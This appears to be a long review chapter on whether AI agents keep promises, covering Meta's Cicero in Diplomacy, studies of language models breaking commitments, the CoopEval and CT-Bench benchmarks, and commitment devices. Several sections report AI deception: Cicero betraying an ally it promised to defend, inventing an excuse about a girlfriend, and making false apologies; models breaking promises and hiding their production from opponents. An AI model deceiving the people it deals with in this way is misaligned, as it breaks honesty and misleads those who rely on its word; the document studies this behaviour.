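Now suppose Germany has a second fleet guarding Denmark, and England has a second fleet in the North Sea. England adds, "You won't need your other fleet, so send it to the Baltic." If Germany does this, England can sail into an empty Denmark. If England planned this attack, it would want Germany to believe the message just as much as an honest ally would. It would also withhold its support in Sweden, to avoid strengthening a new enemy. Germany can still attack Sweden, but it should leave the second fleet in Denmark, where a single English fleet cannot dislodge it.

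England must also consider later turns, because Germany will be slower to trust it again after a betrayal. This loss of trust is the main reason to keep a promise in Diplomacy, and it matters less once the victim is too weak to retaliate or the game is about to end.

### How Cicero planned its moves and messages

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, was the first AI agent to play Diplomacy at a human level while negotiating in ordinary English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues note that agents trained only by self-play had done badly with people even in versions of Diplomacy without messages. Agents trained this way had also done badly with people in Overcooked.

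Cicero first predicted what each of the other players would do. A model trained to imitate people estimated the probability of each possible set of orders from the board and from Cicero's private conversation with that player. A planning algorithm called piKL then adjusted the estimate for the player's own interests. In simplified form, it made the probability of an action *a* proportional to

τ(*a*) · *e*<sup>*Q*(*a*)/λ</sup>

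where τ(*a*) is the imitation model's probability, *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected value to that player, and λ determines how much weight the imitation model gets. Suppose England has promised to retreat, and the imitation model gives an 80% chance that it will and a 20% chance that it will attack. If attacking is worth one point more to England, the chance of a retreat is 77% with λ = 5 but only 35% with λ = 0.5. The full algorithm repeats such calculations, because the value of each player's action depends on what the others do. Cicero had no separate lie detector. It trusted a promise less when the other player stood to gain by breaking it.

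Cicero then chose the orders that would do best against the predicted moves. It also gave some weight to whether its orders fitted its own conversations, but much less than it gave to conversations when predicting other players' moves.

A language model then turned the plan into messages. It was trained on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 human games. The researchers labelled each message with the moves it implied for the sender and the receiver, so the model learned to write messages that matched a given plan. During play, the plan contained the orders Cicero really intended to give that turn and, for the recipient, whichever of the player's likely moves would help Cicero most. Experts judged 93% of the messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version that saw the game but not the plan.

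Finally, Cicero filtered the messages. Some filters removed nonsense and messages that contradicted the plan. Another recalculated what everyone would do after reading a message and discarded the message if it would make Cicero's planned orders less valuable. This stopped Cicero from announcing an attack to its victim.

Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message. In one example, Cicero played France and offered England a truce, and its next move depended on England's reply. When England agreed and asked it to withdraw a fleet, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat and pulled the fleet back. When England refused, Cicero predicted an attack and struck first. When England asked it to pull back two armies instead, Cicero moved only the fleet, because removing the armies would have left it too exposed.

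Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players did not know that one of their opponents was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Negotiations lasted five minutes per turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that this time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

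### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) calls it "an expert liar". In one of the published games, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. A change of mind cannot explain this promise, since Cicero had made the plan with Germany first. In another case, after an outage took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

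Park and colleagues argue that an honest commitment requires the speaker to be sincere when making it and to keep it afterwards. Cicero's design addressed only sincerity, and mainly for the current turn. Its messages about later turns relied on moves that a model of human players predicted as likely, not on its own planner. A promise about next year may therefore have reflected what a person would plausibly promise, rather than anything Cicero planned to do. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not account for how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

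*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that Cicero's deception was an unintended result of a design that concealed hostile plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, gives an example in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026). When Cicero planned to attack a player, its message filter blocked every honest message about the plan, so it sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the player's message in time, an excuse it had presumably picked up from human games. Players often forgave it, and Cicero kept its gains and its ally.

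These cases show that Cicero could deceive people, but not how often it did. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that some opponents were AI agents. Before each round of talks, the players entered the orders they intended to give. A program then extracted the moves mentioned in the messages. It counted a commitment as broken if a sender agreed to a move but left it out of their final orders. It counted persuasion as successful if a player made a suggested move that they had not originally planned.

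| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this count, Cicero broke commitments less often than people did. Yet people suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. The rates of broken commitments are low partly because most messages contain no promise. The detector was also unreliable, since only about half of the cases it flagged were genuine, and it missed 29% of the broken commitments in a sample that the researchers checked. It looked for specific moves, so it would probably have missed Cicero's general promise to defend England. The study supports the claim that Cicero was more honest than its human opponents, but it does not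 refute the examples Park and colleagues found.

### Did talking help Cicero win?

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, although it was only about half as successful at persuading people as people were at persuading each other. To find out how much its messages mattered, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. They sent ordinary English, messages only about moves, or random messages from old human games.

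When Cicero played against itself, the content of its messages made little difference. The most successful kind, messages restricted to moves, gained it an estimated 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Together with the persuasion results, this suggests that Cicero won mainly through tactics. But it might not have beaten people without talking, since a silent player might have struggled to find human allies.

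Players can also communicate through their moves when they cannot send messages. Meta built another agent, Diplodocus, for a version of the game in which players may not talk. Zijlstra describes a game in which Diplodocus played Italy and he played Austria. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which looked like an act of war, but then repeatedly supported his units when they did not need support. He took this as an offer to cooperate and lowered his defences, and Diplodocus attacked him.

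Successful human players talk more. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from thousands of human games. All eight negotiation tactics they studied correlated with gains in supply centres, most strongly discussing specific moves (*r* = 0.24) and building rapport (*r* = 0.20). Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers who held the same number of centres. But a player with good prospects may attract more partners and have more to discuss, so the correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains.

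### Language models that play without special training

Cicero needed training on human games and a separate planner, but by 2025 general-purpose language models could play the full game from a written description of the board. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* describes games in which OpenAI's o3 organised a coalition against Germany while secretly keeping Germany alive, then changed course and took the victory itself. The Claude models kept cooperating even when they needed deception to survive. These accounts come from a few games, so they are weak evidence of how often each model lies.

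*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech et al., 2025) counted the promises broken by four models, each tested as France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o searched the tested model's messages for promises, and another checked whether the model's next orders fulfilled them. The share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2.

| Model | Non-aggression promises broken | Neutrality promises broken | Joint-attack promises broken | Support promises broken |
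|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The models also made different kinds of promises. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were about joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. But this explains little of the gap in how often they broke promises, because Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48% if it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini.

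Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would most have limited their freedom, but lack of skill could also explain the pattern. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a correctly written order for the right unit. The game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders in the main benchmark, and support orders were especially error-prone. Mistral-Small also initially tended to leave most of its units where they were. The judge counted failure to act as a broken promise, so some of the recorded betrayals were probably mistakes. The models' betrayal rates are not comparable with Cicero's, because Duffy and colleagues divided by the number of promises and Wongkamjan and colleagues by the number of messages.

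The models played differently depending on their prompts. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions in three stages, and the final version told models that holding a position never wins and that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of Mistral-Small's orders that left a unit in place fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games with the most aggressive prompt, compared with three out of ten before. A prompt that urges conquest may also make a model more willing to break its word, so the number of promises it breaks may depend on the prompt as well as the model.

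Talking did not always help the stronger player. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale. With messages, its lead fell to 0.65, which was not statistically significant. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations with its neighbours made o3 less likely to take their territory. If so, cooperating can lower a model's score.

Training on the game can add its own incentives. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen3 model with a reward of 1 for each supply centre gained, a bonus of 0.2 for each centre above its starting number, and 0.02 for each message sent while players were planning moves. The reward did not depend on whether the model kept its promises, so a centre taken by betrayal was worth as much as one taken with an ally's consent. During training, the model's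 habits of questioning other players and proposing to divide the map into spheres of influence changed measurably. Yan and colleagues found no statistically reliable evidence of change in how often the model proposed pacts with powers it secretly planned to attack, but their test used short samples of text, which would rarely contain both the pact and the secret plan.

### Better ways to count broken promises

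Comparing a promise with the next move does not show whether a broken promise was a planned lie, a change of mind or a mistake. *When Agents Lie* (2026) addresses this in repeated games much simpler than Diplomacy. Each agent writes a private plan, announces an action publicly and then chooses what to do. The researchers classify a broken promise as premeditated if the private plan already differed from the announcement, and as impulsive if the agent changed course only after the announcement.

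Broken promises also differ in whom they benefit. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models in six kinds of one-shot game and found that the models departed from their announced actions in about 56.6% of scenarios. It separated departures that helped only the agent from those that helped everyone, helped others at the agent's expense, or harmed everyone. Models that broke promises at similar rates differed considerably in how often each of these outcomes occurred. Most of the models usually broke promises without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so, which suggests that many of these departures were not deliberate lies.

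Keeping one's word can also be a disadvantage. In the simulated nuclear crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models declared an intended action each turn before choosing the real one. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had declared 72–75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. In matches without a fixed end, GPT-5.2's consistency made it easy for less predictable opponents to exploit.

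A count of false statements also misses what agents leave out. In the two-player war game *Age of LLM* (2026), models announced 41% of their tank production but only 14% of the missile silos they built. They may have concealed the silos deliberately, like Cicero when it stayed silent before an attack, or they may have forgotten to mention them. Some of their false statements were easier to identify, since 28% of the messages losing models sent near the end of the game threatened something the models could not do.

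### Negotiations that end with a deal

In many negotiations the agreement is the outcome, so neither side has a later turn in which to break it. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for agents that bargained over things like the price of a chair, a lease or a job offer. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their instructions. The final version, published in *PNAS* in 2026, covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to a university release on GlobeNewswire (2026). Agents with warm, friendly instructions did better overall, largely because they reached more deals. One agent, instructed to use "ruthless tactics", drove away so many partners that it struggled to gain much for itself. But in the earlier analysis of about 120,000 negotiations, warm agents got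 less than others when they did reach a deal. Warm agents were also not necessarily honest or generous. One successful agent was instructed to build rapport like a therapist and then use what it learned to extract every possible gain.

### Which capability does Diplomacy test?

Winning at Diplomacy is a poor measure of communication, since Cicero could win with messages that had little measurable effect on its results. Winning depends more on understanding other players, because the success of almost every order depends on what they do at the same time. But winning also takes tactical skill, and the final score does not separate that skill from understanding.

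Diplomacy shows whether agents keep promises when they could profit by breaking them, which is largely a matter of disposition. It cannot test how well agents use commitment devices, because its rules provide none. Testing that would require a version in which players could make some agreements binding.

Diplomacy is better suited to testing whether an agent can tell which promises to believe. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) tries to detect deceptive offers by comparing the moves a player proposes with the moves Cicero predicts. An experimenter could test the same skill in other agents by repeating a single turn, such as England's offer over Sweden, with and without the English fleet that threatens Denmark. An agent that understands the incentives should accept the support in both versions but refuse to leave Denmark empty when that fleet is present. Duffy and colleagues have already replayed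 single turns up to 120 times in other experiments, using about one-eightieth of the computation needed to play as many complete games.

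## Mechanisms that make cooperation hold in CoopEval

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models kinds of commitment device that Diplomacy lacks. The models played social dilemmas first without any mechanism to support cooperation, and then with repeated play, reputation, a mediator or a contract, each meant to make cooperating in even a selfish player's interest.

CoopEval uses four dilemmas. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. In the Public Goods game, three players each have 1 point and may put it into a common pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, so each point contributed returns only half a point to the player who gave it.

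In the Trust Game, an investor who has already entrusted $1 to a partner decides whether to hand over $4 more. At the same time, the partner, who will quadruple whatever it holds, decides whether to share the result equally or keep it all. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. If they differ, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Naming 4 is never worse than naming 5 and sometimes better. Once both players have ruled out 5, they can rule out 4 and then 3 by the same reasoning, so both name 2.

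The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with little reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen3-30B. None was still a leading model by the end of 2026. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points and labelled the actions A0 and A1 without naming the game. They ran every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

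### Repetition and reputation

Under repetition, the same players meet again after each round with a fixed probability δ. The prompt included this probability (80% in the main experiments) and each player's actions in the last three rounds.

Suppose Column cooperates until Row defects, and then defects for good. If Row defects now, it gets 3 instead of 2, but from then on it gets 1 instead of 2 in every round. The expected number of further rounds is

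δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

If Row defects, it gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in each later round. Row expects δ/(1 − δ) later rounds, so cooperating is a best response if this number is at least 1, which means that δ is at least one half. With δ at 80%, Row expects four more rounds, so defecting would gain it 1 point and lose it 4. More generally, if defecting gains *g* once and loses *l* in every later round, cooperating is a best response when δ is at least *g*/(*g* + *l*).

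| Game | All cooperate | All defect | Best result for a lone defector | Lowest δ at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 each | 1 each | 3 | 50% |
| Public Goods | 1.5 each | 1 each | 2 | 50% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 5 each | 2 each | 6 | 25% |
| Trust Game | 10 each | 4 each | 20 | 62.5% |

An agent can use repetition only if it recognizes that its current choice affects how its partner will treat it later. It can still defect in any round, and only the prospect of losing later points deters it.

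Under reputation, each player meets a new, randomly chosen partner every round and sees that partner's record. The calculation is the same as before if later partners punish a bad record, but a record can be hard to interpret. If Column defected last round, it may have cheated a cooperator or punished a cheat. If Row punishes Column in both cases, punishing cheats lowers a player's later payoffs, so players have less reason to do it.

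A rule that avoids this problem starts everyone in good standing. Players cooperate with anyone in good standing and defect against the rest, and a player loses good standing only by defecting against someone who has it. To apply the rule, Row needs to know whom Column played and what that player had done before. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two versions. Reputation− shows only the partner's own recent games, while Reputation+ also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners and of those partners' partners. In both versions, a good record benefits a player only if others reward it.

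### A mediator and a contract

A mediator is a third party that chooses an action for any player who delegates to it. Each model proposed a mediator by stating what the mediator would play if one player delegated and if both did. The models then voted on the proposals, and delegating to the winning mediator became an extra option in the game. For example, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone.

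| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Row delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Row never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and it does better if Column delegates too. Delegating is therefore a commitment to cooperate if and only if Column makes the same commitment. But if the mediator also cooperated for a lone delegator, delegating would be no different from cooperating, and a defector could exploit the delegator.

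A contract changes the players' payoffs but not their available actions. Each model proposed a transfer of points to or from the other players for each action. For example, a contract could make a defector give the other player 2 points. The models again voted, and the winning contract took effect only if every model signed it.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
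| Row defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Row now gets 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, whatever Column does. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation dominant. Signing is worthwhile because both players would otherwise defect and get 1 each, and it is safe because a player who signs alone isn't bound. The mediator is a hard device because it takes the decision away from the player, while the contract is a soft one.

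### What commitment devices can achieve in theory

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) worked out how much devices of this kind can achieve in *A commitment folk theorem*. In one example, a divorcing couple faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each spouse may hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everybody else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, so both spouses can do it and cooperate. The flexible lawyers serve the same purpose as the mediator above.

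The theorem shows that every two-player game with a finite number of options has a set of devices that can support many different results in equilibrium. These are the average payoffs that some mixture of the game's outcomes produces, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1 point, so devices can support 2 points each. They can also support an uneven deal in which both players cooperate half the time and Column defects while Row cooperates the other half, which gives Row 1 point and Column 2.5. Game theorists had long known that repeated play allows the same range of results, and they call such findings folk theorems.

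The proof requires that the players know each other's payoffs and that anyone may ignore the devices and play the original game. Each device must also be able to see which device the other player has chosen, and respond to that choice instead of to the resulting action. Without this last condition, commitments can contradict each other. For example, two shops that each promise to charge $50 less than the other cannot both keep their promises.

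Some results also require a lottery that neither player can rig. Each player submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. The result is random as long as at least one player chooses at random. With more than two players, those who punish a defector must be able to coordinate. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information, who can also set conditions on what they reveal.

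Kalai and colleagues warn that their devices are mathematical constructions that may have no natural counterpart. The theorem also doesn't determine which of the many possible deals the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues suggest that cheap talk can settle this, for example when a buyer and a seller have to pick the same contract from a large pile. In CoopEval, the players settle it by voting.

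Tewolde and colleagues prove a narrower result about their own mechanisms. If an outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, the players can sustain that outcome in equilibrium with a mediator or a contract. They can also sustain it with repetition or Reputation+ if another round is likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether real agents will cooperate.

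### How well each mechanism worked

The payoffs below are on the scale described earlier, from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The averages give equal weight to all combinations of models.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
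| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, only the older GPT-4o cooperated with any regularity. Contracts did best on average, but most of their lead over mediation came from the Public Goods game. Repetition did almost as well as contracts and mediation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and better than either in the Trust Game. It did badly in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 often defected in the first round. Cooperation in Public Goods is also harder to sustain by retaliation, because a player who stops contributing to punish one free rider hurts the third player too.

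An agent that understands repetition should cooperate less when another round is unlikely. Tewolde and colleagues varied the probability of another round (δ) from 70% to 90% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and found little difference. Cooperation is worthwhile at all of these values, so the result doesn't count against the models, but a model that returned cooperation out of habit would have scored just as well. A value below 50% would distinguish habit from understanding, since only an agent that took future rounds into account would start to defect.

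Under Reputation−, average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as δ rose from 70% to 90%, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, which gives early rounds more weight when δ is low. If cooperation fades during a game, the same play will average higher at a low δ. Longer histories did not help either, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle them poorly. *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of the same four dilemmas over as many as 500 rounds, also links longer recall to less cooperation.

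The models differed most when they had a mediator or a contract.

| Model | None | Repetition | Reputation− | Reputation+ | Mediation | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
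| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

These figures are payoffs, so they don't directly measure how cooperative a model was. GPT-4o scored below zero without a mechanism because it cooperated about half the time in most of the games and others took advantage of it. Contracts can raise a score above 1 because they move points between players. In the Public Goods game with contracts, the group came close to full cooperation, but Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than if everyone had defected, while Qwen3 averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's Public Goods average varied so much between repetitions that three runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

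### What happens when successful models spread

Users are likely to switch to agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution. All six models start with equal shares of a population. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation multiplies a model's share by *e*<sup>0.1*u*</sup>, where *u* is its average payoff against the current mix, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

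Without a mechanism, selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The average rose to 0.99 with repetition and to almost exactly 1 with either mediation or contracts. CoopEval could not run the simulation for reputation, where partners change every round.

A model's initial success did not always last. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Qwen3 had the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common, but the second-lowest by the end.

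Only the mix of models changed in this simulation, and no model learned, so the results support a claim about which existing models would spread. A model trained to earn as much as possible might exploit a mechanism in ways none of these six tried.

### Missing the point of a device or refusing it

An agent may leave a good device unused because it doesn't see the device's value, or it may see the value and still decline. Most models in CoopEval could at least design a working device. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. Among the proposed contracts, 94% in Public Goods and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Contracts for the Trust Game were harder to design, and only Claude's worked more than about two-thirds of the time.

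The weaker models had trouble using the mechanisms. GPT-4o and Qwen3 did not consistently delegate to the winning mediator, which largely explains why mediation scored below contracts. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best whatever the others did, then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". It seems to have misapplied a lesson from other games.

The Stag Hunt, which the researchers added as a check, supports the same conclusion. Nobody gains by cheating a partner in this game, so an agent has little reason to refuse a fair contract. Repetition raised GPT-4o's average from 3.3 to 4.4 points out of 5, and Qwen3's from 3.6 to 4.9. Contracts left both at about 3.5. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models.

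Reputation is different because even the stronger models did badly with it. Defecting can be a sensible response to partners who do not reward a good record, and in the experiments, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. In 58% of their written explanations under reputation, they expressed uncertainty about others' intentions. Tewolde suspects that mechanisms work better the more easily an agent can turn them into a decision, and adds that reputation might have done better if the agents had been able to agree on a norm for judging records.

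Agents can also cooperate without understanding why it would benefit them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests a mechanism that gives each player a score for how similar its partner's decisions are to its own. Two players who are certain to choose alike do best by cooperating, since each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity, but according to Tewolde it made little difference whether the score came from relevant tests or was arbitrary. Some models, including Gemini and Grok, cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

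Refusal is easier to see where using a device takes effort. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market in which 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one good and had to barter for two others. An agent could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers also added up to 16 scripted cheats.

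Honest agents earned an average of 1,209 points each when they could only talk, 1,556 with a mediator and 1,130 with contracts. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, partners rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents that saw the penalty for breach as a risk and could trade without a contract. That attitude was reasonable because, even in the baseline, agents met the same partners repeatedly and could see how often each had cheated, which gave them much of the benefit of repetition without a contract.

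The agents also broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. An agent that failed to deliver one unit kept goods worth at most 3 points and lost 6 in penalties, so breaking small contracts cannot have been profitable. More likely, the agents planned poorly, for example by promising goods they then did not have. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once and with a single model, so their ranking is tentative.

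*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) distinguishes the two failures more directly by measuring competence and willingness separately, in tasks where an agent loses nothing by helping another. Some models understood the task but didn't help until they were offered a tiny reward for it. Others struggled to carry out the task and did better with explicit instructions. An experimenter could similarly give one group of models in CoopEval a small bonus for delegating and another group a worked example of the payoffs. GPT-4o would probably benefit more from the example.

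### Whose commitment is it?

One could object that these experiments test how agents use an institution, not whether they can commit themselves. The experimenter enforces every contract and makes every mediator keep to its rule. Once all players have signed a good contract, cooperating has the higher payoff, so even a model that would break any promise for one extra point will cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues themselves tie most commitment devices to institutions, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether the devices come from an outside party or from the players.

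The best reply is that people are in the same position. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's resolve gives its partner nothing to rely on, so the player needs a court, a deposit or something similar to make its promise credible. The player can still recognise that binding itself would be beneficial, write terms that remove the temptation to defect, and reject terms that leave it open to exploitation. CoopEval tests part of this, because the experimenter provided the enforcement and a blank form, and the models had to fill in the terms. Repetition needs less from the experimenter than the other mechanisms, since there is no outside enforcement and the players have to sustain cooperation through their own retaliation.

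The reply is more convincing about the quality of the proposals than about the payoffs. One good proposal is often enough for a whole group, so a model that writes poor contracts can still score well by signing a partner's. The prompt also tells the models that a mediator or contract will be available, so they don't have to notice that they need one. An experimenter could address the first problem by scoring each model only in groups of its own copies, and could test the models' judgement by including some harmful devices, such as a mediator that cooperates even when only one player delegates to it.

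A deployed agent's own abilities are hard to separate from its surroundings. *Empty Commitments* (2026) treats what an agent can do, and therefore what it can meaningfully promise, as fixed by its deployment. For example, an agent that keeps no memory between conversations cannot keep a promise to follow up next week. The agent still needs to know which promises its deployment allows it to keep. CoopEval does not test this because its rules state exactly what every mechanism will do.

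## Contracts that agents write themselves in CT-Bench

A contract in CoopEval is a short list of payments, one for each action. In CT-Bench, a game introduced in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, language models must work out themselves what a contract should cover. They negotiate over routes across a board, where a player may have to help its partner before getting help in return.

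### Earlier contracts with one number to fill in

Earlier work left agents much less to decide. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents in games where one agent could propose a contract and any other could veto it. In one of these games, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. Under the contract, the other agents transferred some reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removed. The researchers wrote this rule in advance, and the proposer chose only the size of the transfer, up to a fifth of the reward for an apple.

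Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if only one agent proposes a contract and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium in which all threats are credible maximizes the group's total reward. However, the proposer can keep the whole gain, because the others will accept any deal that leaves them no worse off. The guarantee can fail if more than one agent can propose contracts.

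Agents also have to learn what a contract is worth before they can choose a good one, and standard training was poor at teaching this in the larger versions of Cleanup. The researchers therefore trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts first, then let them propose and accept contracts themselves. These agents earned at least as much in total as a single program trained to control them all. But someone still had to design a suitable contract for each game, which Christoffersen and colleagues saw as an obstacle to using the method more widely.

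### A promise to pay for a partner's moves

CT-Bench has two players, Red and Blue, who start in the top-left corner of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. These two corners are green, and the other 14 squares are half red and half blue. Entering a square uses up one chip of its colour. Red begins with 14 red chips and two green ones, and Blue with 14 blue chips and two green ones. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, while a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player who uses six chips to reach the goal has ten left and scores 70.

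The prompt tells each model to be selfish and to cooperate only if it benefits. The prompt also gives each player's best route and the chips needed for it, so finding a route is not the main difficulty.

CT-Bench has 80 boards. On 20 of them, both players can reach the goal alone. On another 20, the players are mutually dependent, and each needs two chips from the other. The remaining 40 are asymmetric: Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs help. Two players who never cooperate can therefore both reach the goal on a quarter of the boards.

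In ordinary trading, the players swap chips on the spot, so neither can break a promise. In a version called Pay-for-Partner, players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but they can refuse when the time comes.

The board below follows the game's rules and makes the players mutually dependent.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | blue | red | red |
| 2 | blue | red | red | blue |
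| 3 | red | blue | blue | red |
| 4 | blue | blue | red | goal |

Red plans to go through B1, C1, C2, C3 and D3, and needs blue chips for B1 and C3. Blue plans to go through A2, A3, B3, B4 and C4, and needs red chips for A3 and C4. Each promises to spend chips on two of the other's moves. If both keep their promises, each spends six chips and scores 70.

Suppose the players advance together. Blue pays for B1, Red pays for A3, and Blue pays for C3. Red can now reach the goal without more help, but Blue still needs a red chip for C4. If Red refuses to pay, it saves a chip and scores 75, while Blue is stuck and scores nothing. If Blue expects this, it has no reason to pay for C3, and without that payment neither player finishes.

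Changing the order doesn't help, because if Blue refuses to pay for C3 until it has crossed C4, Blue will be the one that needs nothing more and can save a chip by breaking its promise. An immediate swap of two red chips for two blue ones would solve the problem, but Pay-for-Partner doesn't allow it.

### Three kinds of contract

In games with contracts, players have up to eight turns to reach an agreement before anyone moves. Another language model, Qwen-3-235B, acts as a judge, and its role depends on the kind of contract.

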